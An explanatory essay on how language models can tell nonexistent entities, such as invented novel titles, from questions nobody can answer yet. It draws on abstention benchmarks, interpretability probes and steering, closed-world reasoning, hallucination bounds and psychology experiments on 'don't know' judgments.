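# How language models tell what does not exist from what cannot be known

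## Two kinds of question a model should not answer

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It can reply fluently to almost any question, whether or not a correct answer is available. Researchers call a made-up reply a hallucination, and they call declining to give a definite answer abstention. When a model should abstain, and how it should word its reply, depends on why the answer is missing.

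Suppose someone puts four questions to one model, which has no internet connection:

- Who will win the United States presidential election of 2036?
- Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?
- Who wrote the novel *The Rebel of the Family*?
- Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?

*Starlight Reverie* is an invented title. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) pair it with *Pride and Prejudice* in questions that differ only in the title. *The Rebel of the Family* is a real novel by Eliza Lynn Linton, published in 1880 and little read now.

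Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and a model that declines to say so has also made a mistake. A good reply about the election is that nobody can know yet, perhaps with the date of the vote. A good reply about *Starlight Reverie* is that there seems to be no such novel. When asked who wrote Linton's book, a model should give her name if it has stored it, and otherwise say "I don't know".

"I don't know" is a claim about the speaker's knowledge, so one model can say it truthfully about a book whose author another model can name. "Nobody can know" is a claim about the evidence available to everyone at a given date. "There is no such book" is a claim about the world, and a single copy would refute it. Mixing these up misleads people. A reader told that nobody can know who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a book that does not exist, will assume it has an anonymous author. A student told that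 *The Rebel of the Family* does not exist may remove a real source from an essay. A bare "I don't know" is safer, but it can leave someone searching for an author who never existed. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same complaint and describes training models to explain why a question has no definite answer.

Most scoring is coarser than this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as a response that refrains from directly answering, which includes admissions of ignorance, caveats and objections to the question. A second model then marks each response yes or no for abstention. Under that rule, "nobody can know who wrote *Starlight Reverie*" would probably count as a success.

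### Questions nobody can answer yet

An unknowable question is one whose answer cannot be known because of the kind of question it is. Some are about the future, such as next week's lottery numbers, or about private life, such as what a stranger is thinking. Others are about the present moment, such as the temperature outside, and a model cannot answer them without live data.

"Nobody" is imprecise for the last two sorts, since the stranger knows her own thoughts and anyone with a thermometer can measure the temperature. The status of future events is also debatable. The web essay *In what ways can we can fail to answer a question?* points out that if determinism holds, the lottery result already exists but is inaccessible, while otherwise there is no fact of the matter yet. A model should give the same reply whether or not determinism holds.

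Test builders draw the boundary in different places. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test for systems that search before they answer, puts private facts and future events in the same "answer unknown" category, which covers whatever is not known yet, not determined or not public. An older test, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), sorted 100 of its unanswerable questions into five groups, none of which fits an invented name: no scientific consensus, imagined futures, matters of taste, problems with too many variables, and philosophy.

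Unknowable questions can usually be recognised by their wording. A model can learn cues such as "will", "in 2036", "right now" and "is thinking" without storing anything about the particular election or stranger. The labelling guide in *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) works on this basis. It marks "Will Stock X crash next month?" as unanswerable because the question calls for speculation. It also marks questions as unanswerable if they need outside information that changes over time, unless the prompt supplies that information.

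That exception means that what a model cannot know depends on the tools it has. A model with access to a weather service can answer the temperature question. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) therefore leaves systems with external databases and tools out of its analysis of honesty. *HonestLLM* (2024) asks a model to point out that it cannot access real-time information, or to state how recent its knowledge is. The first reply is no longer honest once a developer gives the model web search.

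The passage of time has a similar effect. Newspapers will print the 2036 result, and models trained afterwards will have learned it. Other events have been public knowledge for months but happened after a model's training data ended. A quarter of the 3,000 test questions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) are about such events. The right reply to these questions is "I don't know, my data stop earlier", since "nobody can know" would be false. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, defines a claim as resolvable if someone can judge it true or false at a specific time on the available evidence.

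### Names with nothing behind them

A nonexistent entity is a named person, work, place, event or term with no counterpart in the world. Researchers generate such names in bulk. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) split real names and recombined the pieces, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and fragments of conference titles into "Methods in Intelligent Human". They searched 3.4 billion documents for each candidate and kept the 62,411 with no exact match. The search shows only that a name does not appear in those documents. *PhantomBench* uses this as a proxy for nonexistence, because absence is harder to establish than presence.

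An obscure entity is real, but the model has stored little or nothing about it. Linton's novel exists and *Starlight Reverie* does not, but a model whose training data included neither title may have little basis for telling the two questions apart. Obscurity depends on the model and is easy to misjudge from outside. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) worked with Pythia, whose training data are public, and counted a question as answerable if a training document contained the answer. An earlier method had counted a question as unanswerable unless the model answered it correctly every time. They found that the training data contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions this method rejected.

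Researchers disagree about how to classify questions about invented names. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) represents a piece of knowledge *k* by a set *Q<sub>k</sub>* of question-and-answer pairs that express it. If the set has members, but the model never gives the right answer a probability above some threshold, the knowledge is unknown to that model. If the set is empty, the knowledge is unknown to everyone. Taken literally, this definition puts the author of *Starlight Reverie* in the same category as the winner in 2036, since neither question has a correct answer to pair with it. Şenol and colleagues instead group fabricated entities with obscure facts and recent events, as things unavailable to the model, and contrast all of these with questions that nobody can answer.

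Nobody can name the author of a book that does not exist, but noticing the problem takes knowledge about that particular title, which varies from model to model. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses *a(x)* for the degree to which a question *x* can be answered, and *c(x, y)* for the model's confidence in a reply *y*. A value of zero for either is enough reason to abstain. For the question about the 2036 election, *a(x)* is enough by itself, because the wording shows that the question cannot be answered, given the date and the available tools, which the notation leaves out. The question about *Starlight Reverie* differs from the one about *Pride and Prejudice* only in the title, so detecting the problem has to draw on what the model has stored.

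"Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*?" assumes that the novel exists. It doesn't, so the question has a false premise, which is an untrue assumption inside a question. If the question is rephrased as "Is there a novel called *Starlight Reverie*?", the correct answer is no. Jung and Gonen asked models both forms of question for this reason.

Other false premises concern things that do exist. Deng and colleagues ask what animal sits on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, but the ornament is a fruit. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes a question about where Jane Smith was buried, next to a text reporting that she is alive and lives in London. A model can catch these errors by recalling or reading the fact that contradicts the premise, but there is usually no such fact to find for an invented title.

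*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) separates formal impossibilities, such as division by zero, from false premises and missing evidence, because the rules of mathematics or of a programming language are enough to show that no answer exists. One of its examples is the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, though models sometimes give it as 0. A square circle is also a formal impossibility, even if it looks like a nonexistent entity, because its definition rules it out.

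| Question | Obstacle | Correct response | What would make it answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will win in 2036? | Future | Nobody can know yet | Waiting |
| What is that stranger thinking? | Private | Only she can say | Asking her |
| How warm is it outside? | Real-time | No live data here | A weather tool |
| Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? | Nonexistent entity | There seems to be no such novel | Someone publishing one |
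| Who wrote *The Rebel of the Family*? | Obscure entity | The author's name, or "I don't know" | Looking it up |
| What animal tops the Wimbledon trophy? | Other false premise | None, it is a fruit | Correcting the question |
| What is 7 ÷ 0? | Formal impossibility | It is undefined | Nothing |

### How a model stores facts

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Itai and colleagues mainly used, each list has 2,560 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in this model. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's list separately. Neither block overwrites the list. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), each adds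 its output to what is already there:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every token that could come next.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a question, and they change with every question. Its weights are the numbers it uses to compute them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every question.

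A language model stores facts in its weights, and a common description treats the feed-forward block as a memory of keys and values, with the formula σ(*x*W<sub>in</sub>)W<sub>out</sub>. The matrix W<sub>in</sub> compares the incoming list *x* with many learned patterns, the keys. The function σ mostly lets the strong matches through. The matrix W<sub>out</sub> then adds the content that goes with those matches, the values. When a model reads "Pride and Prejudice", some keys match the title, and the values they add make "Jane Austen" a more likely continuation. Real models are messier, and one fact can involve many blocks. Still, unlike a library catalogue search, which can return no record, the formula returns numbers for any title.

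### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. To build one for invented titles, a researcher might run a model on 200 questions about real novels and 200 about invented ones, and save the activations at the last token of each question. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the activations that is high for invented titles and low for real ones. The researcher has to test the probe on new questions, because 2,560 adjustable weights can fit a few hundred examples by luck. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers in the hidden layers and say the main limitation is that a probe can detect that information is present without explaining how the model uses it.

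The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three invented titles score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The invented title scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an invented and a real title, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, so even a high value does not determine the score at which a model should abstain.

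An early study, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language* (2024), probed for something close to the difference between "I don't know" and "nobody can know". It looked at places in a text where a small model was unsure of the next token. If a larger model was confident at the same place, the study attributed the small model's uncertainty to a lack of knowledge. Linear probes on the small model's activations predicted these places with an AUROC above 0.9. Comparison with a larger model is an imperfect test, since that model also has gaps in its knowledge.

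Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of a property chosen in advance. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of items, called latents, and rewrites activations as a combination of a few of them. For any one text, nearly all the latents are at zero. This helps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. For the *Pride and Prejudice* question, the active latents might include ones for English novels, authorship and questions in general. Researchers work out what each latent stands for from the texts that activate it. Newer methods, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) groups under "verbalization", pass the activations to a second language model that describes them in words.

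Steering changes the activations during a run. Itai and colleagues took 64 pairs of questions like the two about *Starlight Reverie* and *Pride and Prejudice*. They averaged the activations for the invented names, subtracted the average for the real ones, and scaled the difference to length one to get a direction, *r*. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations *x* with *x* + *m·r*, where *m* sets the strength. With *m* at 16 at some of the middle layers, Qwen3-4B abstained more often on both real and invented names. With *m* at −16, it abstained less often on invented names. Random directions had no effect. Matching the wording within pairs mattered because any other difference between the two sets of questions can affect the direction. Directions built from unrelated sets of questions had weaker effects.

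## Why nonexistence is harder to establish than unknowability

Nobody can yet say who will win the 2036 presidential election or the 2036 World Chess Championship, because neither has happened. A model that has learned this reason from a few examples can apply it to contests it has never come across. There is no similar rule for titles, so learning that *Starlight Reverie* does not exist doesn't help a model judge the next unfamiliar title, which may belong to a real novel like Linton's.

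*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) draws a related distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. Systematic facts follow from rules, so anyone can work out that 17 < 124398 even if nobody has written it down. A model has to learn each arbitrary fact separately because it doesn't follow from anything else. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication date of *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact. On this view, it is a systematic fact that the 2036 result is out of reach in 2026, and an arbitrary fact that *The Rebel of the Family* is a novel.

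The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, from learning theory, measures this difference. It is the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain errors on arbitrary facts. The family of rules "results are unknowable after year *Y*" has a VC dimension of 1, because some choice of *Y* gives 2030 either label, but no choice makes 2030 unknowable and 2040 knowable. A few examples are therefore enough to find *Y*. If any set of titles could be the set of real novels, a thousand titles can be labelled in 2<sup>1000</sup> ways. The dimension then equals the number of titles, and knowing the labels of 999 doesn't help predict the last.

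Training text also contains few direct examples of absence. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, call the set of true negative statements "quasi-infinite", so nobody could write them all down. They consider negatives worth recording mostly when they might surprise a reader, such as the fact that Stephen Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics. Nobody had a reason to write that *Starlight Reverie* is not a novel until researchers needed an invented title. By contrast, newspapers regularly report that an election is too close to call.

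### Closed and open worlds

Long before language models, database designers had to decide what to conclude from a missing record. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) uses the example of an airline's list of flights. If the list has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk can conclude that the flight does not go there. The clerk is relying on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement the database neither records nor implies as false. Under the open-world assumption, such a statement is undecided.

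Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers and three students. The database records four of the twelve possible pairs as "teaches". Someone then asks which teachers do not teach student B. Under the open-world assumption, the query returns nobody, because any of the other eight pairs may be true but unrecorded. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns the two teachers who have no entry with B.

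The closed-world answer is safe only if the list has no gaps. If a database records that one of two people wrote a book, but not which one, authorship cannot be proved for either. The closed-world assumption then implies that neither wrote it, which contradicts the record.

According to Razniewski and colleagues, the closed-world assumption is reasonable for a company's staff or the players in a major sports league, where somebody keeps the list complete, but not for web-scale collections such as Wikidata, which are missing a great deal. However, a system that strictly follows the open-world assumption can never answer "no" to anything. Many databases therefore need something in between, such as a note that a particular list is complete. If the list of Nobel laureates in physics is marked complete, a program can conclude that a physicist who isn't on it did not win that prize.

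A language model that replies "there is no such novel" because it recalls none is in effect making the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from its knowledge as nonexistent. Its weights contain no list of novels and no record of which classes of thing they cover completely. If it made the open-world assumption everywhere, it would have to answer "I don't know" even about a supposed United States president it had never come across. The right assumption depends on the class, and a probability can express how strongly a failure to recall something suggests that it doesn't exist.

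### How much a missing memory proves

Let *p* be the probability that a thing exists, before the model tries to recall anything about it. Let *m* be the probability that the model has no memory of the thing if it does exist. Assume for now that a model never has a memory of something nonexistent. A blank can then come about in two ways. Either the thing does not exist, with probability 1 − *p*, or it exists and the model has no memory of it, with probability *p·m*. Bayes' rule gives the share of blanks that are due to nonexistence:

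P(does not exist | no memory) = (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + *p·m*)

Suppose that nine in ten of the names people ask about are real, so *p* = 0.9. A model will have read about nearly every head of state, so let *m* be 0.01 for them. The formula gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 0.92. Most local musicians leave little trace in training text, so let *m* be 0.9 for them. The formula then gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.81), or about 0.11, barely above the starting probability of 0.10. These numbers are only illustrative, but the same blank can be strong evidence of nonexistence for one class and almost no evidence for another. With *p* at 0.9, nonexistence is more likely than not only if *m* is below 1/9.

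The two assumptions about databases correspond to the extreme values of *m*. If *m* is 0, a blank proves nonexistence, as in a closed world. If *m* is 1, a blank is no evidence, and the probability of nonexistence stays at 1 − *p*.

To use the formula, a model needs an estimate of *m*, which describes its coverage of a whole class. It also has to pick the right class, and it cannot tell from a question about "the singer Dana Holt" whether she is supposed to be famous. The value of *p* depends on who is asking. In a test where half the names are invented, *p* is 0.5, and the figure for local musicians rises to 0.53. A model tuned to do well on such a test could, in everyday use, deny that many real people exist. The assumption about false memories is also doubtful, because an invented name made of familiar parts may not produce a blank.

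A model needs none of these estimates for the 2036 election.

### Facts that appear only once

Statisticians can estimate how much is missing from a sample. I. J. Good published one method, the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new by the share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once. Suppose ten sentences mention birthdays: five mention Einstein's, three mention Marie Curie's, and two each mention a different stranger's. The estimate is 2/10, so there is about a 20% chance that the next sentence will be about somebody new. This works because if you remove one of the ten sentences at random, its subject is missing from the other nine only if it was one of the two strangers.

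Researchers have used this method to estimate how many entities a database lacks. Razniewski and colleagues describe estimating the total for a class in Wikidata as *D* / (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*), where *D* is the number of entities already recorded, *n* is the number in a sample of recent edits, and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number that appear in the sample exactly once. If Wikidata has 800 entities of some class and a fifth of the sample appears only once, the estimate is 1,000, so *m* for the database would be 0.2. In experiments, this and similar estimates converged to the true total for five of eight classes. For a language model, *m* would be higher than for a database built from the same text, because a model can fail to recall things in its training text.

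Kalai and Vempala apply the Good–Turing estimate to facts. Their standard example is the sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday", extended with her reason for going there. Many such facts probably appear once in the training text, if at all. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The share of facts seen exactly once approximates the share of facts in future text that the training text did not contain.
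2. A calibrated model gives claims probabilities that match how often claims of that kind occur in real text. It therefore has to give unseen claims about this share of its total probability.
3. The training text does not reveal which unseen claims are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the share therefore goes to falsehoods.

With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, this gives

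hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. If half of all lunch facts appear once, a calibrated model would get about half of its own lunch stories wrong.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It requires that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that all unseen claims are about equally likely. *Innovation* (2026) points out that if these claims are equally likely to be true but differ in their expected frequency in text, the error term grows with the size of the corpus, and for a large enough corpus the bound becomes vacuous. Kalai and Vempala warn that features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower the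 minimum rate. Their kind of calibration, which concerns meanings rather than individual words, is also intractable to measure for many models. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship empirically, and a later paper by Kalai's group describes the results as largely supporting it.

### What carries over to existence

The 2025 paper extends the result to questions, and to models that can answer "I don't know". It compares generating text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if one counts an item as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

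error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. The factor of 2 arises because each wrongly accepted error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, while the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has exactly one correct answer, chosen at random, and that "I don't know" is always acceptable. Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples whose question is answered there only once. The error rate is then at least

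*s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If *s* is 0.2, *N* is a billion and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least 0.19.

This bound does not apply to "Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*?", because no author is a correct answer. It also doesn't help with "Is there a novel called *Starlight Reverie*?", because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which makes the second term 2 and puts the bound below zero. Another theorem in the paper covers yes-or-no questions. Under it, a model errs at least as often as the best classifier one could build from models of its type, regardless of how many facts appear once.

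The general inequality allows for a question whose only valid replies are "I don't know" and "there is no such novel", but it averages over questions as they occur in training, where questions about invented titles almost never appear. Kalai and Vempala mention a prompt of this sort, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", and set it aside as a separate cause of hallucination.

Models can also invent things themselves, and are notorious for citing books and articles that do not exist. But publications tend to turn up many times, in catalogues, reviews and their authors' web pages, so few of them should appear in training text just once. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, accept this and suggest that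 poor models are to blame, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text. If so, a model's trouble with well-documented classes comes from storage and recall, which better models could improve, whereas its trouble with local musicians arises because the evidence was never in the training text.

Models can also invent meanings for abbreviations. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) report in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* that Claude Sonnet 4 expanded "PGGB" as "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", a body that does not exist.

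Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* does not show that hallucination is inevitable. Its results concern calibrated models, which in practice mostly means models before the later training that turns them into assistants. The 2025 paper describes a simple program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that models can abstain when uncertain. Avoiding falsehoods in this way is easier than establishing that something does not exist. The program would give the same reply about *Starlight Reverie* as about any real novel missing from its database.

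### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach models to abstain, but common tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The researchers propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is three points if *t* is 0.75, and stating this penalty in the question. If a model has probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is *q* − (1 − *q*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*.

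The 2026 paper shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, which fell from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary scoring has one advantage, since real users rarely specify how confident an answer should be.

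This pressure probably affects the two abilities differently. If a test contains only answerable questions about real things, *p* is 1, and the formula above gives a zero probability of nonexistence for any *m*. Answering "There is no such person" never earns a point on this test, while guessing about an obscure person sometimes does. Declining to predict elections doesn't lower the score, because the test has no questions about future elections. A developer who selects models by such scores would therefore discourage denials of existence without affecting the rule about the future. Adding invented names to the test would change this, provided that the marking scheme counts "there is no such novel" as correct.

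### Exceptions on both sides

Some nonexistent things do break a visible rule, which makes their nonexistence close to a systematic fact. "Entermolecule chemistry", from *PhantomBench*, contains a word that is not English, and "Methods in Intelligent Human" seems to lack its last noun. Names can also run past the end of a numbered series. Anyone who knows that Henry VIII was the last English king called Henry can reject Henry IX, Henry XII and any other later Henry without having stored anything about them.

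However, an odd name is weak evidence by itself. *Pride and Prejudice and Zombies* looks like a title someone spliced together for a test, but it is a real novel from 2009. *Starlight Reverie* looks normal. The form of a name can raise or lower *p* in the formula, but it seldom settles the question.

The rule about wording has exceptions too. "When is the next total solar eclipse?" is about the future, but astronomers can answer it to the second. "Will Elizabeth Bennet marry Mr Darcy?" is also worded as a question about the future, but *Pride and Prejudice*, published in 1813, answers it. Conversely, "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" looks like a simple factual question, but a model without live data can only answer with whoever held the office when its training data ended.

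Private facts are the most serious exception. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The question has the same form as one about Einstein's birthday, and whether a person's birthday is public is an arbitrary fact about that person. One further rule can cover every eclipse, but birthdays require information about each person, which makes them more like invented titles than like elections.

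A single question can also combine the two problems. If someone asks whether the sequel to the invented novel *Starlight Reverie* will be a bestseller in 2036, a model can notice the future date and reply that nobody can know yet. The person asking will still believe that the novel exists.

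## How people decide that they do not know

A missing memory is useful only if a person notices that it is missing. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people notice such gaps and what they conclude from them. Their experiments led to the idea that familiarity guides these judgments.

### Fast and slow ignorance

In *Knowing not* (1976), Kolers and Palef asked people whether they had ever visited various cities. People said "no" fastest for Asian cities, more slowly for European ones and most slowly for North American ones. Apparently, the more familiar a city was, the longer they searched their memories before ruling out a visit.

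In *Decisions about ignorance* (1981), Glucksberg and McCloskey controlled what participants knew by teaching them statements such as "Bill has a rifle". Participants then judged other statements as true, false or "don't know". If they had learned nothing connecting Bill with a pencil, the right response to "Bill has a pencil" was "don't know", since he might own one. Participants gave correct "don't know" responses faster than correct "true" or "false" ones. If they had to go through everything they had learned about Bill before giving up, the "don't know" responses should have been slow.

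In another condition, participants learned explicitly that it was unknown whether Bill had a pencil. The right response was again "don't know", but they took longer to give it. Glucksberg and McCloskey explained the delay with a two-stage process. People first search their memory for anything relevant, and if they find nothing, they say "don't know" at once. If they find something, they have to check whether it answers the question. A memory that something is unknown counts as relevant, so people take time to check it.

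Questions about general knowledge gave similar results. People were quick to say that they didn't know whether Ann Landers, an American advice columnist, had a law degree. They were slower to say this about a journalism degree, because they knew things about her that made one plausible.

The two kinds of "don't know" resemble two kinds of question about authors. Someone who has read that nobody knows who wrote *Beowulf* can answer by recalling that fact, but has no such fact to recall about *Starlight Reverie*. A familiar name does not always slow the decision, though. Most people can say immediately that they don't know Ernest Hemingway's phone number, presumably because they know hardly any writers' phone numbers. They judge by the kind of question, much as they would if asked about an election in 2036.

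The time people spend searching also varies. About thirty Canadian students had to say quickly whether they knew the capitals of 45 countries. They took longer to say "no" when more of the other students asked believed they had once known the capital, with a correlation of 0.84. The best-fitting line runs from 1.7 seconds, for a capital that none of the other students thought they had ever known, to 3.4 seconds, for one that all of them thought they had known.

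Long searches for an answer often fail. Ackerman (2026) notes in *It's Time to Opt Out* that people working through a series of problems spend the most time on the hardest ones, where they are least likely to succeed. If they decide quickly that they don't know an answer, they have more time for the other problems.

### "If it were true, I would have heard of it"

Someone who answers "don't know" when asked whether Bill has a pencil leaves the question open, but someone who answers "No, I have never been to Tokyo" makes a claim about the world, largely because they remember no visit. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, call this a lack-of-knowledge inference. A person reasons that they would remember a fact if it were true, and concludes that it is false because they don't remember it. One man they interviewed was sure that he had never shaken hands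 with Richard Nixon, because it was "not something that one would forget". Failing to remember a meeting with a junior diplomat would be much weaker evidence that it never happened.

To find out when people trust the inference, Gentner and Collins gave 14 students short scenarios and asked them to rate how likely something was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a person has seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated how likely it was that this person had also seen a robin. Other versions describe a niece who has seen the same two birds but does not remember seeing a robin, and who is either an expert on birds or a five-year-old who knows little about them. Further versions replace the robin with a wren, which the researchers considered less memorable.

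Over ten such scenarios, the mean ratings were:

| Item | Nothing said about memory | Character does not remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorable, such as a robin | 2.39 | −0.97 |
| Less memorable, such as a wren | 0.12 | −0.59 |

The students thought that a person was more likely to have seen a robin than a wren, but a missing memory counted much more heavily against the robin. A missing memory also counted more when it was an expert's, with an average rating of −1.46, than when it was a novice's, with an average of −0.10, which is close to neutral. In the formula for what a missing memory proves, importance and expertise both reduce *m*, the chance of having no memory of something real.

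People using this inference on themselves have to judge their own expertise. Gentner and Collins suspected that people do this by noticing how many similar things come to mind. If so, a missing memory should count for more in someone who remembers five zoo animals than in someone who remembers two. A second experiment, with another 14 students, found the opposite. The missing memory lowered the ratings by 1.32 points when the character remembered two items and by only 0.63 when the character remembered five. The scenarios no longer called anyone an expert or a novice, so the students may have paid little attention to what the character knew. The experiment left open how people judge their own expertise. Both experiments asked about imaginary characters, so they tested only indirectly how people treat gaps in their own memories.

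Some evidence suggests that the inference works when people apply it to themselves. Gentner and Collins describe an experiment by Brewer and Treyens in which people had to remember the objects in a room. They were most confident that an object had not been there if it was conspicuous. Their confidence was fairly well founded, because they were also better at remembering conspicuous objects that had been there.

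### Familiarity without recollection

The inference fails if something false or nonexistent seems familiar. Psychologists distinguish familiarity, the sense of having come across something before, from recollection, which brings back details such as where and when. A reader may find a title familiar without recollecting a review, a cover or a conversation about it, and cannot tell from the feeling alone where it comes from. *Starlight Reverie*, for example, might seem familiar only because the words "starlight" and "reverie" are familiar.

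The feeling of knowing is a related judgment, in which someone who cannot recall an answer predicts whether they would recognise it. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, studied how accurate these predictions are after people fail to answer general-information questions. The judgments predict later recognition better than chance, but far from perfectly.

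One explanation is that people judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question's terms are. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) proposes the accessibility model, in which the feeling of knowing depends on whatever comes to mind while trying to remember. People often can't tell whether this information is correct, so wrong information can strengthen the feeling too. The two explanations are compatible. In later experiments, familiar terms strengthened the feeling of knowing, and the amount of information that came to mind mattered mostly when the terms were familiar. This suggests that people check familiarity first and search further only if the terms are familiar.

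Sometimes people feel close to an answer that does not exist, which psychologists call an illusory tip-of-the-tongue state. To test whether expecting to know an answer helps produce this feeling, Hagood, Pierre and Fulton, in *Do We Know What We Know?*, gave 99 students a test with 79 answerable questions and 20 that had no correct answer. If the expectation does help, the feeling comes partly from people's inferences about what they should know.

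### Claiming to know invented things

The over-claiming technique measures how often people claim to be familiar with things that do not exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked students to rate 150 people, events, books, products and other items from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Thirty of the items were invented. The page on physical science mixes real terms such as "photon" and "hydroponics" with the invented "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax".

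In signal detection theory, a claim to know a real item is a hit, and a claim to know an invented one is a false alarm. Counting only hits would reward people who claim to know everything, so the theory has separate measures for the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart and the general tendency to say "yes".

The theory assumes that every item produces some amount of familiarity. The amounts for real items form one bell curve and those for invented items form another, which is lower on average but, in the simplest version, equally wide. A person claims to know any item whose familiarity is above some threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

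d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If it is 0, the person cannot tell real items from invented ones. The response bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for people who tend to say "no" and negative for those who tend to say "yes". Paulhus and colleagues reverse its sign, so that higher scores mean more claiming.

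When Paulhus and colleagues counted any rating above 0 as a claim, the students had a hit rate of 0.44 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25. Treating these as the scores of one person, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.25) is −0.67. So

d′ = −0.15 − (−0.67) = 0.52

c = −½ × (−0.15 − 0.67) = 0.41

This person is somewhat cautious and not very good at telling real items from invented ones. If the two curves are equally wide, a d′ of 0.52 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64. If the person lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, the hit rate rises to 0.64, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.43, and *c* falls to −0.09, but d′ stays at 0.52. On a list with no invented items, the higher hit rate would make the person seem to have learned a good deal.

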